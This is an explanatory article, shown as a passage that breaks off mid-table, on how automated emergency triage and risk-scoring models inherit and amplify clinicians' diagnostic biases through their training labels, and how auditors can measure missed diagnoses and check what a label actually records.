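# How automated triage inherits and compounds human diagnostic bias, and how to audit for it

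## How triage systems learn from past diagnoses

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care or, where a service is scarce, deciding who gets it. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this soon after the patient arrives, based on little more than the complaint, the vital signs and whatever is in the chart. The result determines the patient's place in the queue and often the kind of care they get, such as a bed in the main department or a chair in a fast-track area for minor complaints.

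According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse assigns the patient's level, or acuity score, by working through four questions in order. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention at once gets level 1, and one in a high-risk situation gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous drugs. Several means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Abnormal vital signs can then move the patient to a more urgent level.

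Levels 3 to 5 therefore depend on a forecast of what the department will do for the patient, which is different from how ill the patient is. A nurse who expects no tests will give a less urgent score. If the score is less urgent than the illness warrants, the error is called undertriage, and the patient waits while the illness continues. Overtriage is the opposite error, and it fills scarce beds with people who could have waited.

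### Three kinds of automated triage

The first kind of system is used when patients arrive at the emergency department, and it predicts whether they will deteriorate or need admission. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes one that three American emergency departments put into daily use between 2021 and 2023. Several of the paper's authors work for Danaher, the company behind the system. The nurse enters the usual triage information, and within seconds the screen shows a recommended ESI level with a short explanation. The nurse can accept that level or choose another. Other models predict only admission, so that staff can look for a bed early. Becker's Hospital Review reported on one of these in *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. New York's Mount Sinai system built the model from more than a million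 past visits and compared it with the assessments of over 500 nurses. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy.

Scores that rank patients for extra care work more slowly, and patients don't see them. The University of California, Davis health system, which looks after about 160,000 patients, built one to find people who might benefit from a care manager. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes the model, which uses health records and insurance claims to predict each patient's risk of a hospital stay or emergency visit over the next twelve months. A patient with a low score gets no call from a care manager and notices nothing.

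The remaining kind of system uses language models, programs that have learned to interpret and produce text from enormous amounts of it. Some work on clinicians' notes. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes an early example, in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco had a model extract symptoms from the notes of 251,000 emergency visits and judge who needed immediate treatment, then compared the results with the patients' ESI scores. Others take symptoms directly from the patient through a chatbot or an online form, a route that is growing fast in general practice. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that online consultation requests in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, though not every such form uses AI. Researchers' knowledge of these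 systems comes overwhelmingly from hospitals. The same paper notes that none of the 22 studies in a recent review of AI triage had used real patient data from general practice.

In a 2025 survey of US hospitals, 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients, 59% used it to find high-risk outpatients, and 32% ran a chatbot for patients (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The survey had no separate question about emergency triage, so these figures show only how common related tools are.

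### What a model learns from one visit

Front-door models and extra-care scores learn in much the same way. Developers collect past visits and turn each one into a row of features, the facts available at the moment of prediction, such as age, heart rate, main complaint and earlier diagnoses. They pair each row with a label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, such as "admitted to intensive care: yes" or "heart attack within 30 days: no". Training adjusts the model until its predictions, each a probability, fit the labels as closely as possible across all the visits. The trained model can then use a new patient's features to predict a probability.

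Someone has to choose the threshold above which a probability leads to a particular decision. In the system that Levin and colleagues describe, the model estimates the probabilities of critical care (death in hospital or a stay in intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission. If critical care or surgery is likely enough, the system recommends level 1 or 2. It sorts the remaining patients into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission.

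Developers usually report a model's quality as its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random ill patient above a random well one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a meta-analysis, Ashour (2026) pooled four studies of models that predict critical care or deterioration in adults and found an AUC of 0.874. That is good ranking, but as Ashour points out, it does not establish that a model beats ordinary triage at the threshold a hospital uses.

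Calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the recorded outcome rate, is closer to what a nurse needs. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it puts at 10% risk will have the outcome. Developers often leave calibration out. Ashour found that the prediction studies reported it inadequately, and *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* (Dave, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in earlier work on admission. Both measures assume that the recorded outcomes are correct.

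Suppose a 52-year-old woman whose chart lists an anxiety disorder comes in with a tight chest and nausea. The Emergency Nurses Association gives chest pain that might come from a blocked heart artery as an example of level 2, mentions an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) within ten minutes, and asks nurses to pay particular attention to women. The nurse takes her symptoms for a panic attack and assigns her the less urgent level 4. The doctor agrees, orders no electrocardiogram or blood test, writes "anxious, likely panic" and sends her home without discovering that one of her heart arteries is badly narrowed.

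Suppose a woman in her fifties with heart disease arrives with a tight chest and nausea, and a clinician records the visit with a code for anxiety and none for heart disease. Two years later, developers assemble training data for a model that predicts heart disease in patients with chest pain. Their table doesn't distinguish an empty field from a negative test, so both become "no heart disease". The woman is now a missed positive, a patient who had the illness but is recorded as not having it, and the model learns from her record as an example of a patient without heart disease. When another woman in her fifties arrives with the same symptoms and a history of anxiety, the model gives her a low risk score.

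One such row among a hundred thousand would hardly matter, but a pattern of them does. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with these same features, 60 have heart disease. Doctors test half of the group, do no better than chance at picking the ill ones, and find 30 cases. The other 30 are recorded as healthy. The model learns a risk of 3% when the real risk is 6%, and a calibration check against the records looks perfect because the records also show 3%. If the hospital recommends testing at a risk of 5% or more, none of the 1,000 women gets a recommendation, although all of them would at their true risk.

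### Where the error gets in

Several errors occurred between this patient's arrival and the training table, and an auditor needs a different method to find each one. The clinicians first gave the word "anxiety" too much weight. Teaching can make this worse. The Emergency Nurses Association admits that some practice cases in the previous edition of its handbook reinforced bias and departed from best practice on abnormal vital signs, particularly with sepsis and anxiety. The clinicians then decided not to test, so they never got the evidence that could have corrected their judgment. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same true risk, that group is undertested, and its records make its members look healthier than they are.

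The label can also be wrong when the illness is diagnosed late. Suppose a cardiologist discovers the narrowed artery eight months after the emergency department visit. If the label includes only diagnoses made within 30 days, the visit still counts as a healthy example. The doctor's note also stays in the chart. A triage model that uses only vital signs and a list of complaints is not affected by its wording, but a language model processes "anxious, likely panic" along with the symptoms, and every clinician who later opens the chart may also be influenced by it.

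Developers choose which label the system learns to predict, such as a diagnosis code, a positive test, an admission, a death or the cost of later care, and each can mislead in a different way. Hospitals record a patient's death whatever the triage nurse thought, but they admit a patient only if a doctor believes the patient is ill. Developers also choose which patients to include. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (2026) covers adults who went on to observation or hospital care, which leaves out those sent straight home, including our invented patient.

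Nurses can overrule the tool that Levin and colleagues studied, and an experienced nurse may well do so. But a nurse with a vague doubt about a patient has less reason to act on it when the screen recommends level 4. After the tool arrived, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Most of those patients may well belong there, and the shorter stay is a benefit. But a hidden fault in the tool's labels can do more harm when the tool moves more people into the fast track.

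### Inheriting and compounding

A model inherits an error from its training records when it misses the same kind of patient about as often as clinicians did. It compounds the error when the error grows or spreads. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), the economist Mullainathan and the physician Obermeyer argued that health data measure both patients' conditions and their outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms built on these data can "reproduce and even magnify existing errors".

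In the example of the 1,000 women, the model inherits bias when it predicts a risk of 3% instead of 6%, because it learned from records that missed half the cases. The threshold then compounds that bias. The doctors tested half of these women, but if staff follow the recommendation exactly, they will test none. If staff instead test a quarter, they find 15 cases, and when the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted risk drops to 1.5%. This is a feedback loop, because the model's output changes care and the records of that care become the next training data. Errors can also spread without retraining, because a vendor may sell the same model to hundreds of hospitals, including some whose doctors used to test such patients properly.

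If the developers had linked the cardiologist's finding back to the emergency visit, the same row would have carried the opposite label, and the model would have learned that a tight chest and an anxiety diagnosis can go together with heart disease. It might then have flagged patients whom the clinicians habitually dismissed. Whether a model matches the clinicians it learned from, does worse or does better depends a good deal on where its labels come from.

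Leaving out race or sex does not guarantee fair predictions either. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop a triage model there, told Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, that his team does not give the model patients' race or ethnicity because "the algorithms have no conscience" and would pick up biased patterns. He added that this may not be enough, because predictions may still be less accurate for a group whose lists of medical problems have more gaps.

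### Who does the checking

Developers are the first who can check for bias. Hinson's team compares the model's accuracy between groups each time it deploys the model, and found the predictions equally accurate in its own hospitals. This comparison is worth doing and would catch errors from patchy problem lists. It would catch only some missing diagnoses, because predictions count as accurate when they match a recorded outcome.

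*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a national survey, that 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had checked all or most. Another 21% did not know. The hospital's chief information officer typically answered the survey, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick look at the vendor's brochure. Hospitals often shared responsibility for predictive AI, with 66% naming a special committee, 60% naming department heads, and 74% naming more than one body. Since 80% used models from the company that supplies their electronic records, the people responsible for those models have probably never seen the training data. The Davis health system was better placed because it had built its own score. It compared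 predicted with actual hospital and emergency visits by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood.

Regulators can ask for evidence before a tool goes on sale and for reports afterwards. Alamoudi and colleagues want much stricter surveillance after launch, because few published studies of AI triage report ongoing calibration checks, results by subgroup or a system for recording incidents.

An audit can trace the error from the medical records to the system in use. The auditor first checks how often the clinicians who made the records missed a serious illness. The auditor then establishes what the label measures and looks for patients whom nobody tested, because a risk model can't be soundly evaluated without them. The next step is to search for ill people whom the model scores low. Language models need separate tests that change the wording of a note while keeping the facts of the case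 fixed. Once a system is running, somebody has to monitor whether its output is altering the data that will train its successor. An outside auditor, who may be unable to repeat much of this work, also has to decide which documents about the data's origin to demand from the developer and how far to trust them.

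## Measuring the diagnostic errors already in the records

To find out how often clinicians missed an illness, an auditor needs evidence independent of the original diagnosis. A reviewer who has only the chart of the woman with the narrowed artery, which contains the words "anxious, likely panic", will probably agree with that diagnosis. Researchers have found independent evidence in later diagnoses that prove earlier ones wrong, in the treatment patients needed after triage, and in chance events that lead clinicians to treat similar patients differently. These methods miss different errors, so a group of patients can look neglected by one method and well served by another.

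### Starting from the confirmed illness

A look-back study starts with people with a confirmed serious illness and searches their records for an earlier visit that ended with a diagnosis of a harmless condition. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, used linked hospital records from nine US states to find adults admitted for a stroke who had been discharged from an emergency department in the previous 30 days. They counted a probable miss if the doctor at the earlier visit had diagnosed benign headache or dizziness.

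*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) covers 302,837 emergency hospitalizations of Americans aged 65 and over for ten dangerous conditions, mostly strokes and heart attacks. In 4.5% of these hospitalizations, the patient had a potential diagnostic error in the previous nine days. The rate was 3.4% for bleeding in the brain and 17.0% for spinal abscess, an infection that accounted for only 395 of the cases.

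The 4.5% is a share of people who turned out to be very ill, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary emergency visit ends in a wrong diagnosis. Some of the apparent errors are also coincidences, such as a harmless headache on Monday followed by an unrelated stroke on Saturday. A longer search window catches more real misses and more coincidences. An auditor can estimate the number of coincidences by counting similar visits in a period well before the illness, say three months earlier, and subtract it from the total.

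Look-back studies also miss errors when the records they use contain no later diagnosis. Some patients die at home, recover without a diagnosis, or go back to a hospital whose records the researchers don't have. Clinicians dismiss others at every visit, so their illness is never confirmed. A look-back study will therefore understate errors most in the group that clinicians dismiss most persistently.

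Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, used the method to compare racial groups. They studied 1.37 million emergency visits in Florida in 2016 by people aged 18 to 80 with any possible stroke symptom, including vague ones such as headache. If a patient received a stroke diagnosis anywhere in the state within 14 days of a visit with similar symptoms, they counted the earlier visit as a stroke too, whatever the doctor had recorded. By that standard, doctors missed 28% of strokes in Black patients and 16% in everyone else. False alarms were very rare in both groups.

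The gap hardly changed when Philip and Ozkaya allowed for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and the department and hour of the visit, or when they compared patients of the same doctor. It also held for windows of 10, 20 and 30 days. They assumed that the original diagnosis was right for patients who never returned to any hospital, who accounted for about 20% of visits by non-Black patients and 13% of visits by Black patients. They may therefore have undercounted missed diagnoses slightly more among non-Black patients, but leaving these visits out did not change the result.

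Philip and Ozkaya attribute more than 90% of the difference to testing. Black patients with a stroke were 11.5 percentage points less likely to get the brain imaging that the stroke protocol requires, but among patients who did get it, doctors missed strokes about equally often in both groups. The 90% figure depends partly on how they define testing. A patient whose plain CT scan led to a stroke diagnosis counts as tested, but one whose plain CT scan showed nothing, and who got no further scan, counts as untested. This is medically reasonable, because plain CT often fails to show strokes caused by a clot, but it means that the 90% includes cases where doctors stopped after one scan as well as cases where they ordered none.

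A single hospital can repeat the exercise, though it will need several years of records. Suppose it sees 200 strokes a year, 50 of them in Black patients, and its doctors miss strokes at the Florida rates. In a typical year, they would miss 14 of the 50 and 24 of the other 150. Even if doctors treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. At the Florida rates, the gap would be smaller in roughly half of all years. Four years of records, or one year from four similar hospitals, would usually be enough to distinguish the gap from chance.

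Look-back studies are harder for illnesses that develop over months, because it is often unclear at which visit the doctor should have made the diagnosis. Cancer researchers use a cruder marker, the share of patients diagnosed through emergency hospital care. According to *Frequency and prognostic outcomes of emergency diagnosis in 13 non-neoplastic conditions* (2026), around one in five cancer patients in England are diagnosed this way. They do worse than other patients at the same stage of disease, although not every emergency diagnosis was avoidable.

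Another approach is to ask the patients. For *Missed opportunities for HIV diagnosis in Mexico City*, Sierra-Barajas, Caro-Vega and colleagues (2026) interviewed adults who had just started HIV care about their earlier visits. They counted a missed opportunity if a patient had sought care for HIV-related symptoms and got no diagnosis within 30 days, or had needed at least two consultations. They were interested in missed diagnoses among women, whom Mexican health policy does not treat as a key population for HIV and whose doctors may not consider it. Interviews can reveal visits that no database links, but they depend on memory, and patients who now know their diagnosis may remember symptoms differently.

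*Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites a study in which lung cancer diagnosis took 4.2 months for women and 1.5 months for men. The reason is not clear from these figures. Women and men with lung cancer may differ in smoking history, for example, and a doctor may reasonably suspect cancer later in someone who never smoked. Even if no one is at fault, the longer delay can put more women's cancers than men's outside a label's time limit.

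### Comparing the triage level with the care that followed

Look-back studies measure missed diagnoses. Researchers can check triage itself by comparing the level the nurse assigned with the care the patient later received. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) did this for 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020.

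Five emergency physicians and three nurses ranked treatments by how critical they were. The top tier covers life-saving steps in the first hour, such as putting a patient on a ventilator. The next tier covers the same steps when they happen later in the visit, plus a list of urgent drugs. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if they received anything from these two tiers, and a level 4 patient did if they needed a hospital bed or more than one kind of resource. To check the rules, pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 random charts without knowing the computer's classification, and they agreed with it in 96% of cases. Most disagreements involved factors the computer could not easily capture, such as severe pain.

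By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients. Nine in ten of the errors were overtriage, and undertriage affected 3.3% of visits. More worryingly, nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed a treatment from the top two tiers. They put some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs at level 4, and some patients in septic shock at level 3. The undertriage rate also varied threefold between hospitals, so the amount of undertriage in a model's training data depends on which hospitals supplied the records.

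This method is flawed for auditing dismissed patients because it judges triage by later care, which depends on what the doctor believed. When the doctor shares the nurse's mistake, the method can't detect it and may even count it as an error in the opposite direction. For example, a level 4 patient who uses no resources counts as overtriaged. The woman with the tight chest went home from level 4 without an electrocardiogram or a blood test, so Sax and colleagues would have recorded that the nurse rated her as too urgent.

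That makes the group results hard to interpret. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and many other factors, Black patients had an 18% higher risk of undertriage and a 5% higher risk of overtriage than White patients, so nurses' scores for them were less accurate in both directions. Hispanic and Asian patients had about the same risk of undertriage as White patients. The risk of undertriage was 19% lower for women than for men, and 34% lower for people aged 80 and over than for people under 30.

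Nurses at these hospitals may have assessed women and old people more accurately. Or doctors may have given women fewer of the treatments that reveal undertriage, in which case some of the errors would not have been counted. The data can't separate these explanations, but they do show that a group with a history of poor treatment won't necessarily do badly on every measure.

Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, used a measure that depends less on particular treatments. At their Boston hospital, nurses sent patients to areas of the department according to urgency, and staff could move them later. About 52,000 patients finished their visit in the most urgent area. Among these, Black patients had 47% higher odds than White patients of having started in a less urgent area, and Hispanic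 patients had 27% higher odds. Men had 9% lower odds than women. Staff had to notice that a patient was ill before moving them, so the true gaps could be larger if they were slower to notice it in some groups.

Doctors can also correct triage decisions. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared triage scores with the billing units that reflect how much work a doctor does for a patient. It covered 249,829 visits for five common complaints to seven emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. For chest pain, the average score was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients, where a lower score is more urgent. If all the difference between Black and White patients lay between levels 2 and 3, nurses put seven more Black patients than White patients in every hundred at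 level 3. Yet doctors did more work for Black patients (4.32 units) and Hispanic patients (4.13) with chest pain than for White patients (3.55).

The pattern did not hold for every complaint. Black and White patients with shortness of breath got the same average score, and doctors did about the same amount of work for both groups after a fall. Extra work is also an imperfect sign of greater illness. White patients more often had a regular doctor within the hospital network, and an emergency doctor may have to do more for a patient whose history is unfamiliar. Still, in the hospitals that Joseph and colleagues studied, the doctors' later work may be a better guide to illness than the nurses' scores. In Florida, by contrast, doctors did less for Black patients with strokes, so a model that learned from their diagnoses would learn their omissions. An auditor can't assume that one hospital's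 errors resemble another's.

### Accidents that change the care but not the patient

A natural experiment relies on a chance event that changes how clinicians behave without changing who the patients are. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer used one to study heart attacks, with data from 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They first trained a model to predict whether a heart test would find a blocked artery that needed treatment, based on what was known at triage and two years of medical history. They then compared doctors' choices with the predicted risk for patients left out of the training data.

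When a doctor and a model disagree, either may be right, because the doctor can see things the model can't, such as that a patient looks grey and sweaty. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiogram data to their model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had it, so the original model had been overestimating their risk. They therefore used the model only to find groups of patients worth examining, and judged the doctors by what happened to those patients afterwards.

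Doctors both overtested and undertested patients. About 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved, yet doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. Among the untested patients in that group, 15.6% died or had a heart attack or dangerous heart rhythm within 30 days. Common guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk reaches 2%.

Doctors who suspect a heart attack will at least order an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless, even if they judge the patient too frail for treatment. Many high-risk patients did not get one, and 4.3% of those patients had one of these serious events, still twice the guideline threshold. This suggests that their doctors missed the risk.

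The hospital's shifts provide a natural experiment because arrival time determines which triage team patients see, and patients on some shifts get more heart tests than those on others. On average, patients on the high-testing shifts did no better. But among patients in the top fifth of predicted risk, the death rate over the following year was 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of about a third.

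The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. In one comparison of Monday evening shifts, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of the riskiest patients and the lowest-testing shifts tested 16.8%. Three extra tests per hundred patients could hardly prevent 2.6 deaths. The gap in testing may be larger than this, since a second estimate puts the top quarter of shifts at 32.3% and the average at 18.1%. The high-testing teams may also have been more careful in other ways, although Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that this should have helped low-risk patients too. They repeated the analysis, except for the shift comparison, on 4.4 million Medicare visits and again found both kinds of error.

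These errors seem to arise because doctors use a handful of good clues and neglect many weaker ones. A model with 49 variables matched the doctors' testing decisions best, while the best prediction of actual risk needed 224. Doctors also give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain. They can do this without hostility towards anyone, but it will do more harm to any group whose heart attacks more often begin without chest pain.

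*Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) uses a cutoff in hospital software, which displays a patient's body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, next to a category. The category changes to "obese" at a BMI of 30, although someone at 30.1 is physically almost identical to someone at 29.9. If deaths jump at exactly that point, body weight itself can't be the reason.

Deaths in hospital jumped at a BMI of 30, the cutoff where the word "obese" first appears, although the patients' health did not change there. Patients just above the cutoff also received less diagnostic effort than patients just below it. The clinicians whose notes contained the most stigmatizing language accounted for the increase in deaths. There was no similar jump at a BMI of 25, 35 or 40, where the word does not newly appear.

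About 1% of patients just below the line died in hospital, and in a version of the analysis that leaves out patients within 0.1 of the line, the increase was 0.6 percentage points. This result needs repeating elsewhere, because the effect is very large for one word on a screen and the records come from a single Boston hospital. The patients were also already inpatients, and triage nurses may react to the category differently. For an auditor, the finding about diagnostic effort may be more useful, because any hospital can look for reduced testing in its own orders.

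### Different illness or different treatment

Any comparison between groups is open to the objection that the groups may differ in their odds of having the disease. Among the Florida patients who came in with possible stroke symptoms, the Black patients were younger than the others (41 on average against 47), had fewer other illnesses, and somewhat more often had vague symptoms such as headache or nausea. A doctor who tested them less might have been responding sensibly to lower odds of stroke.

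Statistical adjustment alone can't show whether differences in triage scores are errors. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analysed 389,835 adult visits to a Boston emergency department, using a public dataset that developers can use to train models. It matched patients on main complaint, reported pain, vital signs and way of arriving, among other things. Black patients had 24% lower odds of an urgent score than White patients, and men had 16% higher odds than women. But a less urgent score is an error only if the patient was just as ill, and the analysis has no independent measure of how ill patients were.

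Such figures can be ambiguous. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) found that Black children had 30% lower odds of receiving an emergent score than White children. If nurses had been requiring more severe symptoms from Black children before giving that score, the Black children who received it should have been sicker on average, and doctors should have admitted them more often. But their odds of admission were 14% lower than those of White children with the same score. Because admission is a doctor's decision, this could mean either that these Black children were less ill or that doctors also underestimated how ill they were.

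A look-back study removes part of the problem. Every patient in the Florida comparison of missed strokes had a stroke, so it doesn't matter whether strokes are more common in one group. Vague symptoms are still a problem, so Philip and Ozkaya built a risk model to deal with them. They trained it on the strokes the look-back found, including those doctors had missed, so that it would not simply copy the doctors' opinions. They also gave it the patients' race, which let it learn whether the same symptoms meant a different risk in different groups.

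Doctors still tested Black patients 24% less when the comparison was limited to patients in the same tenth of predicted risk who came to the same department at a similar time. This difference in treatment explains an estimated 65% of the gap in testing. The objection is partly right, because the rest of the gap reflects other things, such as differences in symptoms and underlying risk.

The answer depends on how good the risk model is. It uses only coded data, and it ranks risk a little less accurately among Black patients than among others (an AUC of 0.74 against 0.79). If doctors could see a bedside sign that distinguished strokes from headaches better in one group than in the other, part of the 65% would reflect good judgment. Philip and Ozkaya argue that doctors would have recorded any sign that useful. That seems optimistic for a busy emergency department, but an unrecorded sign could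 explain a gap this large only if it were both important and tied to race.

Another check is to compare disparities across types of complaint. Peitzman and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to go straight to the most urgent area when they reported chest pain, breathlessness or other pain, where the nurse has to decide how far to believe the patient. They found no such gap for fever or low blood pressure, which are measured, or for suspected strokes and major heart attacks, for which a fixed protocol sends everyone to the same place. If Black and Hispanic patients were simply less ill, it would be odd for the gap to appear mainly in complaints that depend most on the nurse's judgment.

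This evidence is also limited because the hospital saw far fewer patients with fever (about 4,100) than with pain (about 73,500). Among the 638 patients with confusion, the estimate for Black patients was compatible with anything from less than half to two and a half times the odds. The lack of a visible gap there may only be due to the small number of patients. The result for strokes and heart attacks is firmer because the protocol left no differences to estimate.

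Natural experiments deal with the objection most directly, since patients just above and just below a BMI of 30 have nearly the same bodies. But race and sex don't change with chance timing, so to compare patients by either one, an auditor has to use confirmed illness together with a risk model, or compare complaints that need judgment with those that don't.

National data on stroke-like complaints are compatible with the Florida results. *An analysis of racial inequities in emergency department triage* covers about 4.4 million US visits a year and reports no significant racial difference in triage level or waiting time. The Florida gap arose mostly after triage, when doctors decided whether to order a scan. In the national data, White patients more often left with a stroke diagnosis, but they may not have had more strokes. If doctors elsewhere miss strokes as they did in Florida, some of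 the Black patients without a stroke diagnosis did have strokes.

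## Checking what the training label measures

An auditor who knows how often clinicians missed an illness still has to find out whether the model learned those misses, which depends on its training label. The developer trained the model to predict one column of a table, even if the brochure describes the product as a predictor of stroke, sepsis or "health risk". The column's exact definition specifies which code or event counts, who enters it, and how many days after the visit it may appear. The auditor should get this definition in writing before running any test, because every accuracy figure for the model measures agreement with that column.

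Stroke is an example of the imperfectly measured outcomes that Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned about in 2017. A stroke appears in a hospital's data only if the patient seeks care, a doctor orders a scan, and someone diagnoses a stroke and enters the code. A model trained on the code predicts the result of all these decisions. People who rarely see a doctor, or whom doctors rarely scan, have more strokes than their records show.

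The same warning applies to the features. A past colonoscopy or a visit for sinusitis doesn't affect the brain's arteries, but either is a sign that a patient uses health care readily, and doctors are more likely to scan such a patient and code a stroke. A model can therefore assign a higher risk to someone with a long medical record than to an equally ill person with a short one, and still fit its data very well.

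### How much judgment each label contains

Six labels are common in triage and risk models, and they differ in how many human decisions come between the illness and the record.

| Label | Decisions behind it | Ill patients it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Past triage level | A nurse's estimate within minutes of arrival | Those the nurse underestimated |
| Cost of later care | Every choice by patient, doctor and insurer for a year | Those who get little care |
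| Diagnosis code | A doctor suspects the illness, confirms it and records it | Those whose doctor settled on another explanation |
| Admission | A doctor thinks the patient needs a bed and finds one | Those sent home |
| Test result | A doctor orders the test | Those nobody tested |
| Death | Almost none | Those who were in danger but survived |

A model trained on past triage levels can only learn to assign the levels nurses would. It may still be more consistent than any one nurse, because thousands of hurried nurses make errors in different directions, which largely cancel out in training. Errors that most nurses share do not cancel out, so the model learns them.

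Admission involves less guesswork, since a doctor has examined the patient by then and often has test results. But it still depends on the doctor's opinion, and a full hospital admits fewer people. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues studied uses admission to sort levels 3 to 5, where patients whom clinicians tend to dismiss are most likely to end up.

Once a doctor has ordered a blood test, the result depends little on anyone's opinion of the patient, but the developer still has to choose which test result to use as the label. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk about heart attacks in the emergency department, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2023) asked which variable a diagnostic model is predicting. Two candidates were troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and a particular change on the electrocardiogram. Many heart attacks raise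 troponin without causing that change, so the two labels identify different patients. Untested patients have neither label and need separate methods.

Death is the label least open to opinion, but it is rare. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) analysed 227,091 emergency and hospital encounters in four American health systems, about 0.7% of which ended in death in hospital. A label this rare requires a great deal of data, especially for small groups. It also groups patients saved by treatment with patients who were never seriously ill. A patient with a burst appendix who reaches surgery in time and survives gets the same label as a patient with indigestion, so a model trained only on deaths could learn that her symptoms are not urgent.

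### Predicting cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed how much cost can leave out as a training label, though it may look like the most objective choice because insurers record every payment. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can seldom see how these tools work, but the team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and data on the patients' later health.

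The main comparison covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

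The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and the algorithm predicted it well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Most audits check calibration against the label, and the algorithm would have passed that check.

The result was very different when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the same scores with illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts include only conditions that doctors had diagnosed, so the team also compared blood pressure and HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher and their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage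 points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, differences of that size imply death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively.

The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient cost $1,801 less a year than a White patient, or $1,144 less if the comparison also holds the particular illnesses constant. Black patients cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540), but they were also much sicker, with 1.90 active illnesses each against 1.20. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

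Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap in a fully insured population. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include difficulties with transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. An auditor doesn't need to know how much each cause contributes to see that spending is a poor measure of need.

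To measure the disparity's effect on the programme, the team simulated removing it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, so 46.5% describes the size of the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

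A second experiment comes closer to such a forecast. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions active that year. They then looked at the top 3% of scores among patients held out of training.

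| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of active conditions captured |
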